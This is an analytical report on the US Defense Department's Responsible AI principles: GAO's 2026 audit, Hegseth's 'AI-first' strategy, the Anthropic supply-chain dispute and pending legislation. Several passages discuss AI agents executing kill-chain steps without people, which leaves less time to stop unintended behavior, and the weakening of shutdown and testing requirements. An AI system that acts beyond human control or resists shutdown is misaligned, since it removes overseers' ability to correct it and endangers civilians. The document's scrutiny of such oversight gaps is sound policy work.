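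On training, an earlier GAO audit found that DoD had defined the skills its AI specialists needed but had "not assigned responsibility" for the remaining steps, such as coding the new roles into its personnel databases, DefenseScoop reported. Work on purchasing was also slow. Hicks had asked for recommendations within 120 days, but in 2023, after studying how 13 private companies buy AI, GAO concluded that DoD still needed department-wide guidance. DoD did respond to some criticism, and GAO credited it with building the principles of GAO's AI accountability framework into the department's 2023 strategy.

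### GAO's audit of 2026

GAO spent two years on the October 2026 audit, which a Senate committee requested. Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, it surveyed ten components: the five military services in DoD, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. Each component answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one.

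CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and they thought the true number was probably higher. Ten projects cannot show how common a problem is among so many, and GAO warned against reading its survey that way. They can show that a problem exists. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes, GAO got these answers:

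- All ten components had taken at least one step toward governing their project, and nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to.
- Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Seven expected to monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, and three did not know.

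The answer about requirements is the most worrying, because a contractor builds what the requirements describe, while an oversight body can meet and write reports without changing a system. If the requirements don't include a way to shut the system down, the contractor may have no reason to add one. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close.

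The three "don't know" answers are also hard to reconcile with the adopted principles, which require DoD to test a system across its "entire life-cycle". The four components that had identified no risks may be running safer projects, or they may have looked less hard for risks. The survey figures alone are not enough to tell which.

The Working Council could have helped with problems like these, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. GAO conducted its survey almost entirely within this gap, so the results may reflect a low point for the program. Officials from four components told GAO they had problems in those months that collaboration would have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks under the 2022 pathway, and the Air Force struggled to get useful practices from other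 components while it set up its own oversight, as Bot Mutiny reported. The council has met again since, but it has no charter setting out how often it must meet or what its members must do.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary, as the board wanted its steering committee to do, until August 2025, when DoD made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

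GAO recommended that DoD give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. DoD agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that DoD had done neither by October 22. DoD did not answer NPR's question about when it would. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

### Is the lack of enforcement a flaw or a choice?

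Critics can point out that, outside the weapons reviews, an office that ignores the principles faces few consequences. Czyz made much the same point about the 2021 tenets, telling NPR that they came in a memorandum and not in a department instruction. Under DoD's 2023 strategy for data and AI, components also set their own pace, carrying out the work according to maturity levels they assess themselves.

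DoD can reply that it meant to leave the work to the components, which CDAO officials described to GAO as a "federated, collaborative approach". There is a good case for this, because the people who run a hospital system or a submarine's sonar know far more about its likely failures than a policy office in Washington does, and they control the money needed to fix them. An office with ten people could not review 378 projects properly, and requiring its approval for every project would delay harmless software along with dangerous software. The components must also still follow the law of war and DoD's ordinary testing requirements.

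This explains why the CDAO should not do the work itself, but not why nobody at the center reliably checks whether the components have done it. The decentralized design was reasonable, but it depends on a few jobs that only the center can do, such as passing on what one component has learned to the others and noticing when one of them has stopped trying. DoD failed to maintain those jobs, leaving them to a council that did not meet for months and a division with three people.

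Some problems are also too big for a single component to solve. An Air Force respondent to GAO's survey complained that suppliers of proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms. One program office may have little chance of changing a large AI company's terms, but DoD as a whole is a much more important customer and could make disclosure a condition of sale.

DoD could keep its decentralized approach and still enforce the principles. It could issue an instruction that requires every program to include them in its requirements, have the component's Responsible AI lead sign those requirements, and let the CDAO inspect projects in which a mistake could kill someone. That would take more than three people, but probably not many more than the ten DoD authorized in 2023.

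## The 2026 AI strategy and the standing of the principles

### What Hegseth ordered

DoD's main AI order of 2026, a six-page strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), instead favored speed and fewer checks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on January 9. He wrote that DoD must become an "AI-first" fighting force, and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". (An AI system is aligned if it does what its makers and users intend.) The five principles do not appear in the memorandum.

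The passage on Responsible AI has the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and contains these orders:

- DoD must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and the CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity.
- DoD must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
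- The CDAO must bring all of DoD's existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

A usage policy is an AI company's list of things customers may not do with its models. A supplier that accepts the "any lawful use" clause agrees that DoD may use its AI for anything the law permits.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering. It can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that DoD made for itself rather than rules Congress enacted. In a January 12 speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, he described a "barrier removal SWAT team" with the same power, according to Lopez's official report, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also said "gone are the days of equitable AI" and redefined Responsible AI, "effective immediately", as "objectively truthful AI capabilities"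 that DoD uses securely and within the law.

DoD already had to obey the law, so that part of the definition adds nothing. Truthful output and security are worth having, but the definition omits human judgment, testing and the ability to shut a system down, which took up most of the board's report.

### How each principle fares

Hegseth openly rejected only the "equitable" principle. He associated the word with diversity policy and social justice, whereas the board had mostly used it to mean avoiding unintended harmful errors. Part of the duty to avoid such errors could survive under the new definition, because a model that keeps misreading the scans of patients with rare diseases is not giving truthful answers. But the memorandum's standard of objectivity concerns responses to "user prompts", which suits a chatbot much better than software that recognizes vehicles. Average scores can also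 hide these errors, so someone has to test for them deliberately, and a team may now hesitate to run a test that sounds like "equitable AI".

The strategy puts the most pressure on the "reliable" principle, which requires DoD to test systems throughout their lives. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". Each new model is a different system to test, so testers would have at most a month for each one.

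Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a passage about eliminating "blockers", which could mean either the tests themselves or whatever slows them down. Faster testing would be welcome, but the Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive tests altogether where only DoD policy requires them. Hegseth prefers "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from users within days. That is a sensible way to improve software for writing memos, but a flaw in a targeting system might be discovered only after a strike on the wrong building.

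The memorandum does not forbid the off switches that the "governable" principle requires, and the department needs them more now that it accepts imperfect alignment. But the projects Hegseth wants to speed up could make them harder to use. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The more of these steps agents take without waiting for a person, the less time people have to notice unintended behavior and stop it.

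The "responsible" and "traceable" principles are largely unaffected. Hegseth did not change who is accountable for an AI system, and the memorandum does not change the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. He also ordered program managers to obtain enough documentation for other companies to connect their products to a system. That documentation might improve traceability slightly, though DoD would not learn from it what data a supplier used to train a model.

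### Whether the principles are still in force

There is no public sign that DoD has withdrawn the 2020 memorandum that adopted the principles, and the strategy does not explicitly rescind it. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as an approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles", and it included the memorandum in its history of DoD's guidance without mentioning a withdrawal. GAO treated Hegseth's order on usage policies as a clarification of Responsible AI, not a replacement for it. GAO's account is good evidence of how DoD's guidance stood at the time, though it is not a legal ruling.

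However, the principles can lose most of their force even if no one withdraws them. A secretary's memorandum is an internal order that the next secretary can override with another. Where the principles conflict with the strategy, as they do on bias, staff will presumably follow the secretary they work for. The Barrier Removal Board could also waive, project by project, rules that rest on the principles. The CDAO has orders to align older guidance with the strategy, and its officials told GAO that they plan to write new AI policy or revise existing policy.

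The principles have a firmer base in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which applies them to AI in weapons. That base may not last either, because on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered DoD to rewrite the directive, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) warned of confusion because Hegseth had neither repeated nor rescinded DoD's preference for "meaningful human control". That phrase is stronger than the directive's wording, but the warning is fair. One secretary's memorandum includes an order to minimize bias, and a later secretary's memorandum dismisses "equitable AI" without explaining how much of the earlier one still applies.

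### Law, trust or testing

The "any lawful use" clause has a better case behind it than the talk of utopian idealism suggests. An elected government, unlike an AI company, answers to voters, Congress and the courts for how it fights. A company can also change its usage policy overnight. If suppliers each prohibited different uses, a commander might have to find out which model a tool ran on before giving an order, and a supplier could in effect veto an operation that Congress had authorized.

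This is a good argument against letting suppliers write the rules. It does not show that DoD should have no rules of its own beyond the law, and DoD has long had some, including the weapons reviews in Directive 3000.09. The law also tends to lag behind technology. For example, a law that lets officials look at certain records may have done little harm when there were too many for anyone to read, but AI can read all of them.

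DoD has made a case for ethics rules that should appeal to Hegseth, because it is about speed. It argued in its 2022 pathway, as GAO noted, that Responsible AI overcomes hesitancy and so speeds up adoption. An operator who distrusts a targeting aid may check every result by hand and lose the speed DoD bought it for. Engineers' trust matters too, as DoD learned when Google gave up Project Maven. But the evidence that written principles produce this trust is thin. Soldiers may trust a tool because it keeps working, and many of the Google protesters wanted their company out of the project, so a list of principles would not have satisfied them.

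Testing may therefore matter more than a legal opinion or an ethics code, because neither shows how often a system mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, and a commander who doesn't know the error rate can't properly judge whether using the system is lawful. For most of DoD's AI, better testing would probably do more good than better principles. But the principles help people decide which errors to measure and how many to tolerate, and a test can't settle whether DoD should do something at all.

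The dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, raised both kinds of question. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 DoD responded with what Liang called "unprecedented coercive actions" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Testing could settle much of the argument about weapons by showing whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, but it could not settle the argument about surveillance, because a model that works perfectly only makes surveillance more thorough. For surveillance, the strength of the argument for "any lawful use" depends on how well the law protects Americans' privacy, and writing that law is up to Congress. The argument explains why DoD would refuse Anthropic's terms better than it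 explains the designation, since DoD could have refused them and bought from someone else. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted this on September 25 and upheld the designation by 2 to 1. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). As of mid-November the appeals ruling stood, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

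### Section 1533 and the 2026 defense act

Congress gave the principles some statutory support in December 2025, a few weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law. Section 1533 requires DoD to form a team to assess its AI models. The team's framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with DoD's ethical AI principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this requirement because Congress enacted it.

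The section also requires the team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, much as the board proposed in 2019. The team must also create a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI, which DoD has mostly lacked outside weapons.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out several weaknesses. Congress set no minimum standards for performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. The framework is not due until June 2027, and DoD has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, DoD could replace a model many times before then. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in DoD use it each year, so the assessment might not cover a targeting tool for a small special operations unit. The CDAO, which leads the team, was already short of staff for Responsible AI.

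Another possible loophole is that DoD could rewrite its principles before the team finishes, and the team might then check models against the new version.

Two other sections of the act relate to the board's earlier concerns. Section 1535 required DoD to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, co-chaired by the deputy secretary, by April 1, 2026. The board had asked for a similar committee in 2019, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that DoD had created this one. Section 1061 requires DoD to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and to explain why in an unclassified notice. This lets Congress question a waiver but not block it.

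### The bills of 2026

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would do the most to protect the principles by name. It would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so DoD could not weaken the requirement by rewriting them. DoD would also have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. An unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operators could not attack any target that a person had not already selected. The Arms Control Association had asked the board for a similar restriction. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* deal with human judgment and command responsibility.

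The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, does not name the principles, but its five duties follow them in the same order and often in similar words.

| Principle | Adopted text, 2020 | Coons-Reed bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | DoD personnel exercise judgment and care, and answer for development, deployment and use | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", monitor autonomous weapons, and answer for the same stages |
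| Equitable | "Minimize" unintended bias | "Ensure accuracy" |
| Traceable | "Relevant personnel" understand the technology | DoD promotes "an appropriate understanding" of the technology |
| Reliable | Testing across the whole life cycle | "Routine testing" across the whole life cycle |
| Governable | Ability to shut down systems with "unintended behavior" | "Human intervention" to shut down systems with "unintended or illegal behavior" |

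The last row would require that a person be able to stop the machine, which is most of what Danny Hillis wanted in 2019. "Accuracy" is less likely to offend Hegseth than "equitable" and is easier to measure, but an average can hide poor performance in particular cases. The bill also sorts systems into two levels of risk, which is a start on defining "appropriate", though it doesn't specify what people must do at either level.

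The bill's choice of reviewer is a more serious flaw. It gives the weapons reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The same under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board and has orders to remove delays, which makes the official a poor choice to conduct reviews that could delay fielding. The present system of three reviewers is safer.

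Liang reported that on June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee put language largely based on the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the 2027 defense act, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also make the director of operational testing responsible for checking that systems work under realistic conditions, while DoD's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The committee also lists a central repository for AI incident reports among the provisions.

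The House draft is less specific and defers more to DoD, but it goes further than the current directive in one respect. It would require DoD to write or revise rules for AI that helps plan operations and choose targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The weapons reviews can miss such software when a person makes the final selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal a "big change" and said DoD had used a lot of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favored oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the limits as the technology improved.

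None of these proposals is law yet. The House passed its version of the defense act on July 22 by 219 to 206, MeriTalk reported. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 on July 14, with Democrats objecting to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. On December 3, Congress was still weighing what to include in the act, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If the House's approach to AI prevails, DoD will write most of the new rules itself.
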